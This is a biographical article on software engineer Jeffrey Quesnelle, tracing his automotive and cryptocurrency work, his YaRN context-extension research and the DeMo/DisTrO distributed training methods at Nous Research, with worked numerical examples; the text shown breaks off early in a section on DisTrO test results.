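# Jeffrey Quesnelle (emozilla): from automotive software to Nous Research

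## Car networks, an emulator and cryptocurrency: his work before AI

Jeffrey Quesnelle, who goes by emozilla online, is an American software engineer and a co-founder of Nous Research, a company that builds open AI models and software for training them over the internet. AI researchers know him mainly for helping to develop YaRN, a method that lets a language model handle longer texts, and DeMo, a method that reduces the data computers must exchange while training a model together. Before working on AI, he spent about 15 years in the car industry, wrote a free game emulator, measured the privacy of a cryptocurrency and published code for trading on the Ethereum blockchain.

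Three terms from his later career are useful to know first. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further, cheaper training that adapts an existing model to a task or style.

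On his personal site, Quesnelle lists an undergraduate degree in computer science and mathematics from Oakland University, in the suburbs of Detroit, and a master's in computer science from the University of Michigan-Dearborn. The master's dates from 2018, when he submitted his thesis. In the thesis, he thanks Daniel Steffy of Oakland for teaching him how to do research and write it up. The two had published a paper in 2015 on scheduling a conference so that as few attendees as possible have to choose between talks they want to hear.

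### Intrepid Control Systems

Quesnelle's main employer before AI was Intrepid Control Systems, a private company in suburban Detroit that makes hardware and software for vehicle engineers. The company history in its *About Intrepid* begins in July 1994. His RSA Conference speaker biography, *Jeffrey Quesnelle*, gives his title as software development manager and describes him as lead software architect of Vehicle Spy, Intrepid's tool for developing and debugging the networks inside cars.

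A modern car contains dozens of small computers. One runs the engine, and others handle the anti-lock brakes, the airbags and the stereo. In most vehicles, they communicate over a protocol called Controller Area Network (CAN), according to Hackaday's *the year of the car hacks* (2015). Every controller on a CAN wire receives every message, and a message is little more than an identifying number and a few bytes of data. To find out why a warning light keeps coming on, an engineer has to record this traffic, translate the bytes into readable quantities such as speed or temperature, and often send test messages to see how a controller reacts. Engineers use Vehicle Spy for this kind of work.

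He also co-wrote *Automotive Ethernet* (Kozierok, Boatright and colleagues, 2014), a reference book on a technology then arriving in cars alongside CAN. It explains how Broadcom's BroadR-Reach standard adapted Ethernet, the wired network used in offices and server rooms, to the electrical and environmental demands of a car. It covers the technology from physical wiring up to internet protocols and audio and video streaming, and compares Ethernet with CAN and other older vehicle networks. Intrepid published the book. The catalogue of SAE, the automotive engineers' society, dates it to 20 October 2014, while Quesnelle's list of publications gives 2015.

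Quesnelle's automotive work included security. A basic CAN message carries no proof of who sent it, so a device with access to the wire can imitate a legitimate controller. According to his RSA Conference biography, Quesnelle worked with carmakers and their suppliers on cybersecurity standards for new passenger vehicles, and regularly presented at the Car Hacking Village of DEF CON, the annual hacker convention. DEF CON's forum describes a contest at the village, which was new in 2015, where visitors attack real automotive technology in challenges the organisers prepare with the industry.

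The dates of his employment at Intrepid are uncertain. His undated RSA Conference biography lists 15 years in the automotive industry, but not the years he joined or left the company. The book links him to Intrepid by 2014. In his thesis he thanks the company for supporting his further education, which indicates that he still worked there in 2018 or had only recently left.

He also first encountered neural networks in the car industry. In a March 2025 interview, *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind*, he recalls that engineers working on autonomous driving trained networks to find the lanes on a highway. He says the networks did this far better than hand-written code, but were brittle and needed a lot of tuning.

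### nds4droid and the DTE Energy flaw

Outside work he wrote nds4droid, a free, open-source app that lets an Android phone run games made for the Nintendo DS handheld console. A post on his blog marks the app's first birthday on Thursday 22 August, which puts the first release in 2012. He built the app on DeSmuME, an existing open-source emulator, and contributed what he knew from his job about making such code run on Android. Volunteers added translations, a new file browser and a faster execution engine. He once put the number of users at half a million. He no longer maintains the app.

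Quesnelle's posts about rival emulators are the earliest clear statement of how he thinks about open source. In *nds4droid release 41*, from 2013 or shortly before, he accuses the developer of an app named DSoid of "actively stealing" DeSmuME's code and making money from it. Some readers had evidently expected him to be as hostile to DraStic, a closed-source competitor to his own emulator, but he defended it. DraStic's author, known as Exophase, had written the program from scratch and in Quesnelle's view had every right to keep the code private, though Quesnelle wished he would open it. He objected to people taking shared work and selling it as theirs, not to closed software itself. He charged nothing for nds4droid and ran no advertisements because he had grown up using free emulators and saw the project as "my turn to give back".

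In early 2016 he found a security flaw in Insight, an app that let customers of his local electricity company, DTE Energy, track their energy use. The app fetched data from DTE's servers with requests that included a parameter named "filter". The CERT Coordination Center's official notice, *DTE Energy Insight app vulnerable to information exposure* (Wassermann, 2016), credits Quesnelle with reporting that a logged-in customer could change this parameter and obtain limited information about other customers. CERT notified DTE on 3 February, and the flaw became public on 10 March, after DTE had repaired its servers and Quesnelle had confirmed the fix.

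### Following coins through Zcash

His best-known work from this period concerns a similar kind of leak, in which a system reveals more than its users expect. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so anyone can follow coins from one address to the next, and once someone links an address to a real name, they may be able to see much of that person's spending. Zcash, which launched in 2016 from a modified copy of Bitcoin's code, has transparent addresses that work like Bitcoin's and shielded addresses that hide their owners' balances and payments. The network checks shielded payments with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. Zcash users call the coins held at shielded addresses the shielded pool.

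Only a payment from one shielded address to another is fully private. When coins move between a transparent address and the pool, that address and the amount are public. The developers themselves had warned, in Electric Coin Company's *transaction linkability*, that if the same amount enters and later leaves the pool, an observer can guess that the two movements are linked.

In *On the linkability of Zcash transactions*, Quesnelle (2017) measured how often this happened. In a blog post of the same title, he wrote that he suspected many people were passing coins through the pool to disguise where the coins came from. No exchange or web wallet accepted shielded addresses at the time, so anyone who wanted to spend or trade those coins had to move them back out.

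He found that up to 4 October 2017, 19.6% of all Zcash transactions had involved the shielded pool, yet the pool held on average only 3.5% of the coins in existence, so coins were evidently not staying there long. He then searched the whole blockchain for what he called round-trip transactions, in which a deposit into the pool and a later withdrawal were for exactly the same amount, and no other pair in the history of Zcash matched that amount.

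Suppose, for example, that Alice sends 12.48305127 coins into the pool, and twenty minutes later 12.48305127 coins leave it for a new transparent address. Zcash amounts can have eight decimal places, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If no other pair matches, the rule links the two addresses. If Alice had sent in a round 10 coins, as many other people do, there would be several candidate pairs and the rule would discard them all. If she had taken out only 5 of her coins, there would be nothing to match.

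Quesnelle also ran a looser version of the search, looking for pairs that differed by one or two common fees. For example, if Alice first moved her coins to a second shielded address and paid a fee of 0.0001, 12.48295127 would come out. He found only 873 such pairs.

The exact rule found 10,075 pairs, which carried 919,220 of the 2,911,734 coins that had ever entered the pool, or 31.5%. About half of the round trips took between five and fifteen minutes. According to the paper's text, 96% of the pairs fell within two hours, but the counts in its table put 93% within two hours and 96% within a day. The largest deposits were the easiest to match, and 236 of the top 250 were part of a round trip. Many of these came from mining pools, groups of people who combine their computers to earn newly created coins and share them.

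A match is circumstantial evidence. Quesnelle wrote that the conclusion was "not definitive", since two amounts could still be equal by chance. A match also does not reveal anyone's name or show that the same person deposited and received the coins. In the mining pools' case, the operator put the coins into the shielded pool and the members received them. The match exposed the members' addresses, although they may have believed that a payment out of the shielded pool hid its source.

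Electric Coin Company replied the same day with *New Empirical Research into Zcash Privacy*. Quesnelle had sent the company a draft in advance, and it praised the work and stressed that he had found no vulnerability in Zcash itself. It also went through his published list of matches and found that 84.64% began with newly mined coins. The protocol required miners to pass such coins through the pool before spending them, so most of the round trips were compulsory, not attempts to gain privacy. Only the remaining 15.36% might have come from users who misunderstood what the pool could do for them.

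In *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash*, Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2018) at University College London soon tested the rule on a longer stretch of the blockchain, up to January 2018. The rule linked 12,841 pairs, which carried 28.5% of all coins ever deposited. The researchers thought false matches very unlikely because hidden transfers inside the pool would have to split or merge other people's coins into exactly the right sum, and 9,487 of the matched amounts ran to all eight decimal places. But 87% of the linked coins belonged to miners or Zcash's founders, whom the team had already identified by other methods. Those methods accounted for 65.6% of the value withdrawn from the pool, and Quesnelle's rule added only 3.5 percentage points.

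The rule appears to be sound. The 31.5% is a share of the coins that entered the pool, mostly miners' coins, so it does not mean that a third of the people who wanted privacy had lost it. The introduction to Quesnelle's thesis, *An Analysis of Anonymity in the Zcash Cryptocurrency* (2018), mistakenly gives the figure as 31.5% of "all Zcash coins". Tracing miners' coins still weakens everyone else's privacy, because a shielded coin is private only while it could be any of many coins in the pool, and each coin an observer can trace reduces the number of possibilities.

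In his thesis, Quesnelle places the study within a longer account of money and the mathematics behind Zcash's proofs. He argues that electronic cash needs privacy and fungibility, meaning any unit is as good as any other, and that Bitcoin does badly on both. In the paper, he advised users to make a fully shielded payment after putting coins into the pool, and to leave some coins there when withdrawing.

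### MEV and the Uniswap quoter

On his site, Quesnelle lists his interests as AI, theology and cryptocurrencies, "especially MEV". MEV, or maximal extractable value, is profit made by choosing which transactions enter a blockchain block and in what order. In Blockworks' *Espresso’s Gunter on tackling Ethereum’s MEV problem*, Gunter explains that some participants can insert their own transactions among other people's.

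The simplest case is arbitrage. If a token costs $100 on one exchange and sells for $103 on another, a trader can buy it on the first, sell it on the second and keep the difference. That trade closes the gap, so the next person to try it gets nothing. The order of trades in a block therefore determines who makes the money, and whoever arranges the block can sell the first place or take it.

A trader also needs to know how large the trade should be, which Quesnelle's code helps work out. Uniswap is an exchange that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum. Traders there buy from and sell to a pool of two tokens, and each trade moves the price. Suppose, again with invented numbers and ignoring fees, that a Uniswap pool behaves as if it held 1,000 tokens and $103,000, so that its price is $103. The pool keeps the product of its two holdings constant, so if it holds x tokens and y dollars, someone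 who sells it d tokens receives y × d / (x + d) dollars. Suppose also that a trader can buy any number of tokens elsewhere at $100. Selling 10 to the pool brings in $1,019.80, a profit of $19.80. Selling 15 yields a profit of $22.17. Selling 40 brings in $3,961.54 for tokens that cost $4,000, a loss of $38.46, whereas the trader would have made $120 if the price had stayed at $103.

In Uniswap V3, the calculation is harder because each person who supplies tokens can confine them to a chosen range of prices. A large trade may use up the tokens in one range and spill into the next, which holds a different amount. A quoter is a program that calculates the result of a trade in advance. Another team's tool, *V3 Quoter*, follows the usual procedure. It calculates how much of the trade the current range can absorb, subtracts that from the total, moves to the next range and repeats until nothing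 is left.

Uniswap's official quoter works by starting a real swap and cancelling it once the answer is known. According to Uniswap's documentation, the quoter's functions would ideally be "view" functions, which only read the blockchain and are therefore cheap for other programs on Ethereum to use. Quesnelle's uniswap-v3-static-quoter is read-only in this way. An arbitrage program can use it to price many trade sizes and routes before committing to one, and a trading contract can use it to check its expected proceeds in the middle of a transaction.

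Uniswap V3 went live in 2021, so the quoter probably dates from that year or later. Little else about this part of his career is documented. His site confirms that he was interested in cryptocurrency and wrote the code, but it lists no employer in the field and doesn't make clear whether he traded with the quoter himself or wrote it for others.

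## Open AI models under the name emozilla, and the YaRN paper, 2022–2023

In an undated blog post about his project *literAI*, Quesnelle writes that he did some programming of shaders, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), at his previous job and went to Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference a few times. Around 2018, he was surprised by how much of the discussion in that field had turned to deep neural networks. He had concentrated on cryptography as a student, so he took an early version of Udacity's online Deep Learning Nanodegree to learn about them. The course covered backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a network's weights, and the standard exercise of recognising handwritten digits, and it ended with generating pictures of faces. He found it insightful but "a bit gadget-y", and did not think that artificial intelligence was imminent. Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT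 were released in 2022.

He doesn't name the previous job, but the description fits Intrepid Control Systems. If it was Intrepid, he had left by the time he wrote the post, probably in early 2023.

### txt2imghd, literAI and the complaint about APIs

On 22 August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Anyone could download it and run it at home, which Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, called the crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E. Quesnelle's first known project with an open AI model, txt2imghd, followed within two weeks, before the language-model research that made him known. On 4 September, the developer of *Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022), a browser interface for the model, credited txt2imghd with the idea for the interface's upscaling feature.

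The program makes larger and more detailed pictures than Stable Diffusion does alone. It generates an image, enlarges it with another model, Real-ESRGAN, uses Stable Diffusion to redraw the enlarged picture piece by piece, and blends the pieces together. With default settings, it needs no more graphics memory than ordinary Stable Diffusion. Quesnelle adapted the method from GOBIG, a feature of an earlier image program. Another developer's version on Replicate, *cjwbw/stable-diffusion-high-resolution*, has been run about 73,000 times.

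His next projects dealt with language. His personal site describes transformers-openai-api as a server compatible with OpenAI's Completions API, which programs use to send text to OpenAI's models and receive a continuation. With the server, developers could use software written for that API with an open model instead. In the literAI post, he lists the server among the things he had written over the previous six months, so it probably dates from late 2022 or early 2023.

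He also explains in the post that he wanted such a tool because the most interesting models kept turning out to be available only through a paid API with rate limits. He learns by running code on his own machine, stepping through it and changing things, and he wanted to run silly experiments in a loop without fearing the bill. As with the closed-source emulator DraStic, he did not object to companies making money. He admitted that he had probably spent more on renting GPUs for open models than he would have on API fees.

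literAI was his attempt to do without the APIs. It takes the text of a novel and produces an illustrated podcast in which two hosts, Alice and Bob, discuss the book. While he was building it, a developer called yacine released scribepod, which did something similar with an OpenAI model. Marginal Revolution's *New entry into the podcast space* (2022) reproduces yacine's announcement of a script that turned research papers into a podcast, dated 31 December 2022. If that script was scribepod, Quesnelle finished literAI around the turn of the year or soon after.

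The instructions for emozilla's *literAI* code list a model for each stage. A version of Google's T5 that Peter Szemraj fine-tuned to summarise books (long-t5-tglobal-xl-16384-book-summary) condenses the novel. COSMO-XL, a dialogue model from the Allen Institute for AI, turns the summaries into a conversation, which differs on every run. FLAN-T5-XL, Google's instruction-following version of T5, writes short descriptions of scenes from the book, and Dreamlike Diffusion 1.0 draws them. TorToiSe produces the voices. The pipeline runs on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which is expensive but which a hobbyist could own.

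Quesnelle conceded that a large commercial model would write better scene descriptions than FLAN-T5. The pipeline made no API calls, but it still depended indirectly on OpenAI because COSMO was trained on SODA, a collection of dialogues generated by an OpenAI model. Quesnelle also contributed some of the SODA data to Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open-source ChatGPT.

### The context window and RoPE

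A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the number of tokens it can process at once. In the March 2025 interview *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind*, Quesnelle recalls experimenting with choose-your-own-adventure stories, which he had grown up with. The best open model he had was a T5 with a window of 512 tokens. Meta's LLaMA, released in early 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens, only a few pages of text, while ChatGPT's was about 4,000. Closing that gap seemed impossible to him at the time.

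LLaMA encodes word order with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It scores how much one token should influence another by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adding up the results. RoPE splits each list into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by an angle θ per token, the rotations of tokens at positions m and n differ by (m − n)θ, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens.

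The pairs turn at different speeds. Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, uses lists of 128 numbers, so there are 64 pairs, and pair d (counting from 0) turns by 10,000^(−2d/128) radians per token. The fastest pair turns one radian, or about 57 degrees, per token and completes a full turn in 6.3 tokens, so it separates neighbouring words sharply. The slowest takes about 54,400 tokens.

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) uses the slow pairs to help explain why a model fails on texts longer than those it trained on. Llama 2 trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, over which the slowest pair turns 27 degrees. By token 10,000 the pair has turned 66 degrees, an angle it never reached in training.

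### Interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and dynamic scaling

The simplest remedy, position interpolation, divides every position by the same factor. A model trained on 2,048 tokens can process 4,096 if their positions are numbered 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, because the last position still falls within the trained range. In the interview, Quesnelle says he found this method by chance while tinkering with LLaMA's code, described it on Reddit's LocalLLaMA forum, and then heard from Bowen Peng, who had been working on something similar but more advanced.

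The YaRN paper's credits differ from his recollection. It attributes position interpolation to a research team led by S. Chen and to a developer called kaiokendev, who arrived at it at about the same time. The only forum post by emozilla that it cites concerns a later idea, dynamic scaling. Quesnelle may have found the halving trick independently, but the paper does not credit him with finding it first. He did use it in LLongMA-2, a version of Llama 2 that he released with Enrico Shippole and kaiokendev. Interpolation and some fine-tuning had extended the model's context from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens.

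Interpolation slows all the pairs equally. With a factor of 16, the fastest pair turns 3.6 degrees per token instead of 57, and the model has trouble telling adjacent words apart. Peng and his co-authors report that this method could extend earlier models' windows about eightfold before their output began to degrade, even after fine-tuning.

Peng's first improvement, which he published on Reddit as bloc97, was "NTK-aware" scaling. The name comes from the neural tangent kernel, a theory that suggests neural networks struggle to learn fine detail if their inputs contain no rapidly changing components. To extend the context by a factor of s, Peng left the positions unchanged and multiplied the 10,000 in the RoPE formula by s^(128/126). With s = 16, the 10,000 becomes about 167,000. The fastest pair then keeps its speed, the slowest turns 16 times more slowly, and the slowdown increases gradually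 in between.

This worked much better than interpolation on models without further training. However, it did not slow some of the slow pairs enough. Pair 50, for instance, takes about 8,400 tokens to complete a full rotation, so it never completed one in training, yet the new formula slows it only about ninefold. Towards the end of a 65,536-token text, it reaches angles that did not occur in training. Users therefore had to set s higher than the extension they wanted and find a good value by trial and error.

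Quesnelle's contribution was to let the factor grow with the text. A fixed factor of 16 distorts the positions even in a one-page prompt, and the model still breaks down abruptly once the text exceeds the new limit. Dynamic scaling recalculates the factor whenever the model processes the text:

s = max(1, current length / trained length)

For a model with a trained length of 4,096 tokens, s stays at 1 up to that length, and the model behaves exactly as before. It rises to 1.5 at 6,144 tokens and 2 at 8,192. Peng and colleagues write that "Dynamic NTK", which combines this adjustment of s with NTK-aware scaling, first appeared in emozilla's Reddit post. In the post's title, emozilla wrote that the method "further increases performance", apparently referring to Peng's post.

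Models usually store the keys of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Dynamic scaling complicates this because the rotation of every earlier token changes when s changes, so a program has to store the keys before rotating them.

### How YaRN works

YaRN, short for "Yet another RoPE extensioN method", grew out of this exchange. Peng improved his method and submitted the new version, "NTK-by-parts", as the first proposed change to Quesnelle's code repository scaled-rope. The two then wrote the paper with Honglu Fan and Shippole. It appeared in 2023 and at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. The paper cites the earlier posts and code but does not otherwise specify each person's contribution.

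NTK-by-parts treats each pair according to r, the number of full turns it makes within the trained length. For LLaMA models, the authors recommend leaving pairs that make more than 32 turns unchanged and dividing the speed of pairs that make less than one turn by s. Between those limits, the new speed is a weighted average of the original speed and the original divided by s. The weight on the original speed is (r − 1)/31, which rises from 0 at one turn to 1 at 32.

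Suppose a model trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens has to read 65,536, so that s = 16. The fastest pair makes about 652 turns in 4,096 tokens, and YaRN leaves its speed unchanged, so adjacent tokens stay 57 degrees apart. The slowest makes 0.075 of a turn, so YaRN divides its speed by 16, and it now covers the same 27 degrees over 65,536 tokens it used to cover over 4,096. Pair 32, in the middle, makes about 6.5 turns. YaRN blends its original and divided speeds, giving the original a weight of 0.18, so the pair turns at 23% of its original speed. In Llama 2, these rules leave 21 pairs unchanged, slow 18 by a factor of 16 and blend the speeds of the remaining 25.

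YaRN adds one more step, which makes attention more selective. It multiplies every query and key by

sqrt(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1

where t is a "temperature" that controls how evenly the model spreads its attention. The authors found the formula by trying different values on LLaMA models of four sizes and fitting a curve to the best results. For s = 16 it gives about 1.28. Since both the query and the key grow by this factor, their score grows by 1.28 squared, or about 1.63. If one token originally scored a point more than another, it received 2.7 times as much attention, and now it receives 5.1 times as much. A program can build the multiplication into the table of rotations it prepares in advance, so the extra step costs no computing time and requires no change to the attention code.

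### What the tests found

In the paper's fairest test, the researchers extended the original LLaMA 7B from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with each method in turn, fine-tuning each version for 400 steps. They then measured perplexity on ten long documents from Proof-pile, a collection of mathematical texts. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next token. A value of 4 is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Without extension, LLaMA 7B scored 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

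| Method (s = 16) | 2,048 tokens, no fine-tuning | 32,768 tokens, no fine-tuning | 2,048 tokens, fine-tuned | 32,768 tokens, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | over 100 | over 100 | 5.70 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | 5.23 | over 10 | 4.39 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 6.04 | over 10 | 4.14 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 4.61 | 3.45 | 4.19 | 2.77 |

YaRN adds only rescaled attention to NTK-by-parts. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned is usable at 32,768 tokens only with the rescaling. In a fine-tuned model, most of the benefit comes from treating the pairs differently, and the rescaling adds little.

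The results for dynamic scaling were mixed. The YaRN paper says that Dynamic NTK works "exceptionally well" on models without fine-tuning, but the experiment it cites used dynamic scaling with interpolation and with YaRN, not with the NTK-aware method. Elsewhere in the paper, Dynamic NTK scored 5.97 at twice the trained length, against 3.90 for dynamic interpolation and 3.67 for dynamic YaRN. This comparison put Dynamic NTK at a disadvantage because it needs a larger factor than the formula supplies. Quesnelle's rule did well with YaRN, where it kept the original score of 4.05 on short texts and gave 3.45 at 32,768 tokens.

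For their main models, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on books cut into segments of about 64,000 tokens. After 400 steps, or roughly 1.7 billion tokens, the 7B model had a perplexity of 2.42 at 65,536 tokens but failed at 131,072. They then doubled the scale factor s to 32 and trained for another 200 steps on segments of the same length. The new version had a perplexity of 2.37 at 131,072 tokens, twice the length of the segments used in fine-tuning.

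In a second test, the models had to find a five-digit number hidden in long passages of meaningless text. Both sizes of the 128k YaRN model averaged 99.4% accuracy across lengths up to 128k tokens. Meta's Code Llama 13B, which used a form of NTK-aware scaling, did equally well, although its perplexity was getting worse at that length. Finding one number is easy, and success shows little about whether a model can follow an argument or plot through a long text.

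The YaRN paper reports small declines on some short tasks, although it concludes that the method has "no downsides". On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 7B model's score fell from 43.8 to 42.5 in the 64k version and 41.7 in the 128k version. The 13B model's score fell from 55.8 to 52.8 and 51.9, respectively. Other scores changed little, and the 7B model improved slightly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages.

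Extending Llama 2 7B to 64k tokens took only 256 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, and the 128k version took 128 more. The YaRN paper compares this with 640 GPU-hours for the eightfold extension by interpolation from Chen's team and 6,400 for Code Llama. These figures do not isolate the effect of the method, because the projects used different starting models, target lengths, training data, and numbers of steps. Chen's team, for example, extended the first LLaMA from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

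LLongMA-2, the interpolation model Quesnelle had worked on, provides a closer comparison. It took 1,000 training steps to extend Llama 2 7B to 8,192 tokens and reached a perplexity of 3.34, while YaRN reached 3.35 in 400 steps. This supports the paper's claim of 2.5 times fewer training steps, though LLongMA-2 was trained on a different dataset and the paper gives no result for it at 400 steps.

### Later use

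Other developers adopted the earlier methods before YaRN was released. Code Llama raised the RoPE base to 1,000,000, and Alibaba's Qwen 7B used Dynamic NTK.

By 2025 Alibaba's researchers were using only part of YaRN. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that read up to a million tokens. The researchers trained them in stages on texts of up to 262,144 tokens, raising the RoPE base from 10,000 to 10,000,000. To reach a million tokens when the model is in use, they kept YaRN's attention formula, which gives about 1.14 for the remaining fourfold extension. They replaced its treatment of the pairs with Dual Chunk Attention, which divides a text into chunks and renumbers the positions so that no two tokens are numbered further apart than in training.

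Their results also suggest that adjusting positions can't fully replace training on long texts. The 14B model scored 37.6 on the 128k version of RULER, a set of long-text tasks, after training on sequences of 32,768 tokens, and 87.6 after the 262,144-token stage.

*Jet-Long*, a method published in July 2026, combines normal RoPE for nearby tokens with rescaled positions for distant ones. Its developers criticise methods that fix one scaling factor in advance, because a large factor harms performance on short texts and a small one fails on long texts. Jet-Long adjusts the factor to the current length of the text and leaves the model unchanged for short inputs, as Quesnelle's rule did in 2023.

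## Co-founding Nous Research and training models over the internet, 2023–2025

Nous Research began as a group of volunteers. In Schwartz's *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (2025), co-founder Karan Malhotra dates the group to 2022 and says its members met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter. They fine-tuned open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and released their own versions under the name Hermes.

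Quesnelle came to Nous through his work on context windows. He recalls in *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind* that after he posted about this work on Twitter, a developer known as Teknium invited him to a private Discord server with about 30 members, whom he recognised as big names in open-source AI. The server later became Nous's public one. His posts were about Llama, so he probably joined in 2023, after the group had formed.

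The company dates from 2023. A Chinese news report, 茄子's *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿* (2026), names four co-founders: Quesnelle, Malhotra, Teknium and Shivani Mitra. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model using machines distributed* also calls Bowen Peng, the lead author of YaRN, a co-founder. The Chinese report, which reproduces Quesnelle's LinkedIn page, lists a past job that his own site omits, as chief engineer at Eden Network, a blockchain infrastructure company. That job fits his interest in MEV.

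PrivacyTools, a wiki, lists a $5.2 million seed round for Nous in January 2024, and Schwartz puts its total seed funding at around $20 million. In April 2025 Paradigm, a venture firm that specialises in cryptocurrency, supplied almost all of a $50 million Series A. Nous then had about 20 staff.

News reports often say that this round valued Nous at $1 billion. Schwartz's anonymous source called the figure a "token valuation", which normally means the total price of all the units of a cryptocurrency that a company might issue, not the price of its shares. Nous had not yet decided whether to issue a token. The $1 billion is therefore hard to compare with the $1.5 billion that The Wall Street Journal reported for the next round, in October 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* that the later round raised $90 million from investors including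 Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund, and that Nous did not publish a valuation.

### "What if we don't get Llama 4?"

Fine-tuning requires an existing model, and in 2023 the volunteers relied mostly on Meta for one. "What if we don't get Llama 4?" Quesnelle asked in *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models*, a September 2024 podcast with Peng and Midha. He said the closed companies would keep improving while the open-source community would be "dead in the water". Nous couldn't build a Llama 4 itself because it didn't have 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It had many supporters who might lend their GPUs, but those GPUs were connected only over the internet.

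In the March 2025 interview, he added that giving away expensive models made little economic sense for the companies doing it, so nobody could count on them to continue. He thought the community lacked GPUs and a way to make scattered ones work together. He did not see data as the obstacle, since anyone could collect text from the internet.

Meta did release Llama 4 in April 2025, but that July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Volunteers still depended on companies to release models, but by then they had more companies to choose from. Nous borrowed the architecture of its largest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and later picked a ByteDance model as the basis for a new Hermes.

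### Why training needs fast links

A model learns from a gradient, which lists small corrections to each weight that would have improved the model's last predictions. In data-parallel training, every machine holds a complete copy of the model. At each step, the machines compute gradients on different text, average them and apply the same change, so the copies stay identical.

The gradient has one number for each weight, so for a model with 1.2 billion weights, it takes up 2.4 GB at two bytes per number. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard run in which 32 H100s trained a model of this size in 25,000 steps over 17.1 hours, or about 2.5 seconds per step. Sending 2.4 GB over a 100-megabit home connection takes 3.2 minutes, so sending it 25,000 times would take almost eight weeks.

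Data centres solve the problem with special cables. Quesnelle mentions links of 400 or 800 gigabits per second between GPUs. At 400, the same gradient takes a twentieth of a second to send. He and Peng wanted to know whether the machines had to share the whole gradient.

### How DeMo works

Quesnelle compares Decoupled Momentum Optimization (DeMo) to JPEG, the image format. Colours in a photograph mostly change gradually, so a computer can describe a block of pixels as a sum of waves and throw away the faint ones without much visible harm. The discrete cosine transform converts a block of numbers into the strengths of its component waves. DeMo applies this transform to what each machine has learned.

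Training programs rarely apply a raw gradient. They use momentum, a running total in which older gradients gradually fade, and ordinarily every machine has the same total. In the algorithm that Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) set out in *DeMo*, each machine keeps its own momentum, M, and at every step does the following:

1. It adds its new gradient, G, to the momentum: M ← βM + G. The factor β is slightly below 1, usually 0.999 in the tests.
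2. It divides M into blocks, applies the cosine transform to each and picks out the k largest components, Q.
3. It subtracts what it is about to send from its own momentum: M ← M − α × inverse transform of Q. With α = 1 it subtracts everything it sends.
4. It exchanges Q with the other machines, and all of them update the weights, W: W ← W − η × sign(inverse transform of the sum of all Qs).

The sign in the last step means that every weight moves by the same small amount, η, and the exchanged data only decides whether it goes up or down. (The full rule also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.)

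Suppose two machines are training a model with only two weights, where k = 1 and α = 1. For a block of two numbers, the transform gives their average and half their difference, apart from a constant factor.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | (6, 4) | (3, −5) |
| Average | 5 | −1 |
| Half-difference | 1 | 4 |
| Component sent | average, 5 | half-difference, 4 |
| Same component, decoded | (5, 5) | (4, −4) |
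| Left in the momentum | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The decoded components add up to (9, 1), so both weights go down. The full momentums would have added up to (9, −1) and moved the second weight up. The compression has caused a mistake, but the leftovers let the machines correct it. If the next gradients are (2, 0) on A and (0, −1) on B, then, ignoring the slight fading, A's momentum becomes (3, −1) and it sends the half-difference, 2. B's becomes (−1, −2) and it sends the average, −1.5. These decode to a total of (0.5, −3.5), so the second weight goes back up.

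Real blocks have 64 × 64, or 4,096, numbers. With k = 8 a machine sends eight of them, but it also has to send their positions, so in the tests the data shrank about 88-fold, not 512-fold. The subtraction in step 3 was essential, because without it the machine kept selecting the same components and training suffered. Subtracting only a fifth of what the machine had sent (α = 0.2) worked better than subtracting all of it.

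Quesnelle credits the original idea to Peng, who had worked in signal processing and wondered whether gradients behaved like audio signals. Quesnelle says it took about a year to get the idea working, and "we had to believe it was going to work" before there was any evidence. The third author of the first version was Diederik Kingma, co-inventor of Adam, from which the standard optimizer AdamW derives. Kingma did the work in a personal capacity before joining Anthropic, according to a note in the paper. Three researchers from the University of Texas at Austin had joined by the ICLR conference version, Peng, Chen and colleagues' *DeMo* (2026). The paper lists Peng and Quesnelle as contacts but doesn't specify which of them did what, so Quesnelle's share of the design and code is uncertain.

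### What the tests found

Nous published its first results before it published the method. The report on DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet), Nous's name for the whole family of methods, came out on 26 August 2024. DeMo followed about three months later, although the project's readme, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *DisTrO*, calls it the "original seed research/idea for DisTrO". Kingma is not among the DisTrO report's six authors.

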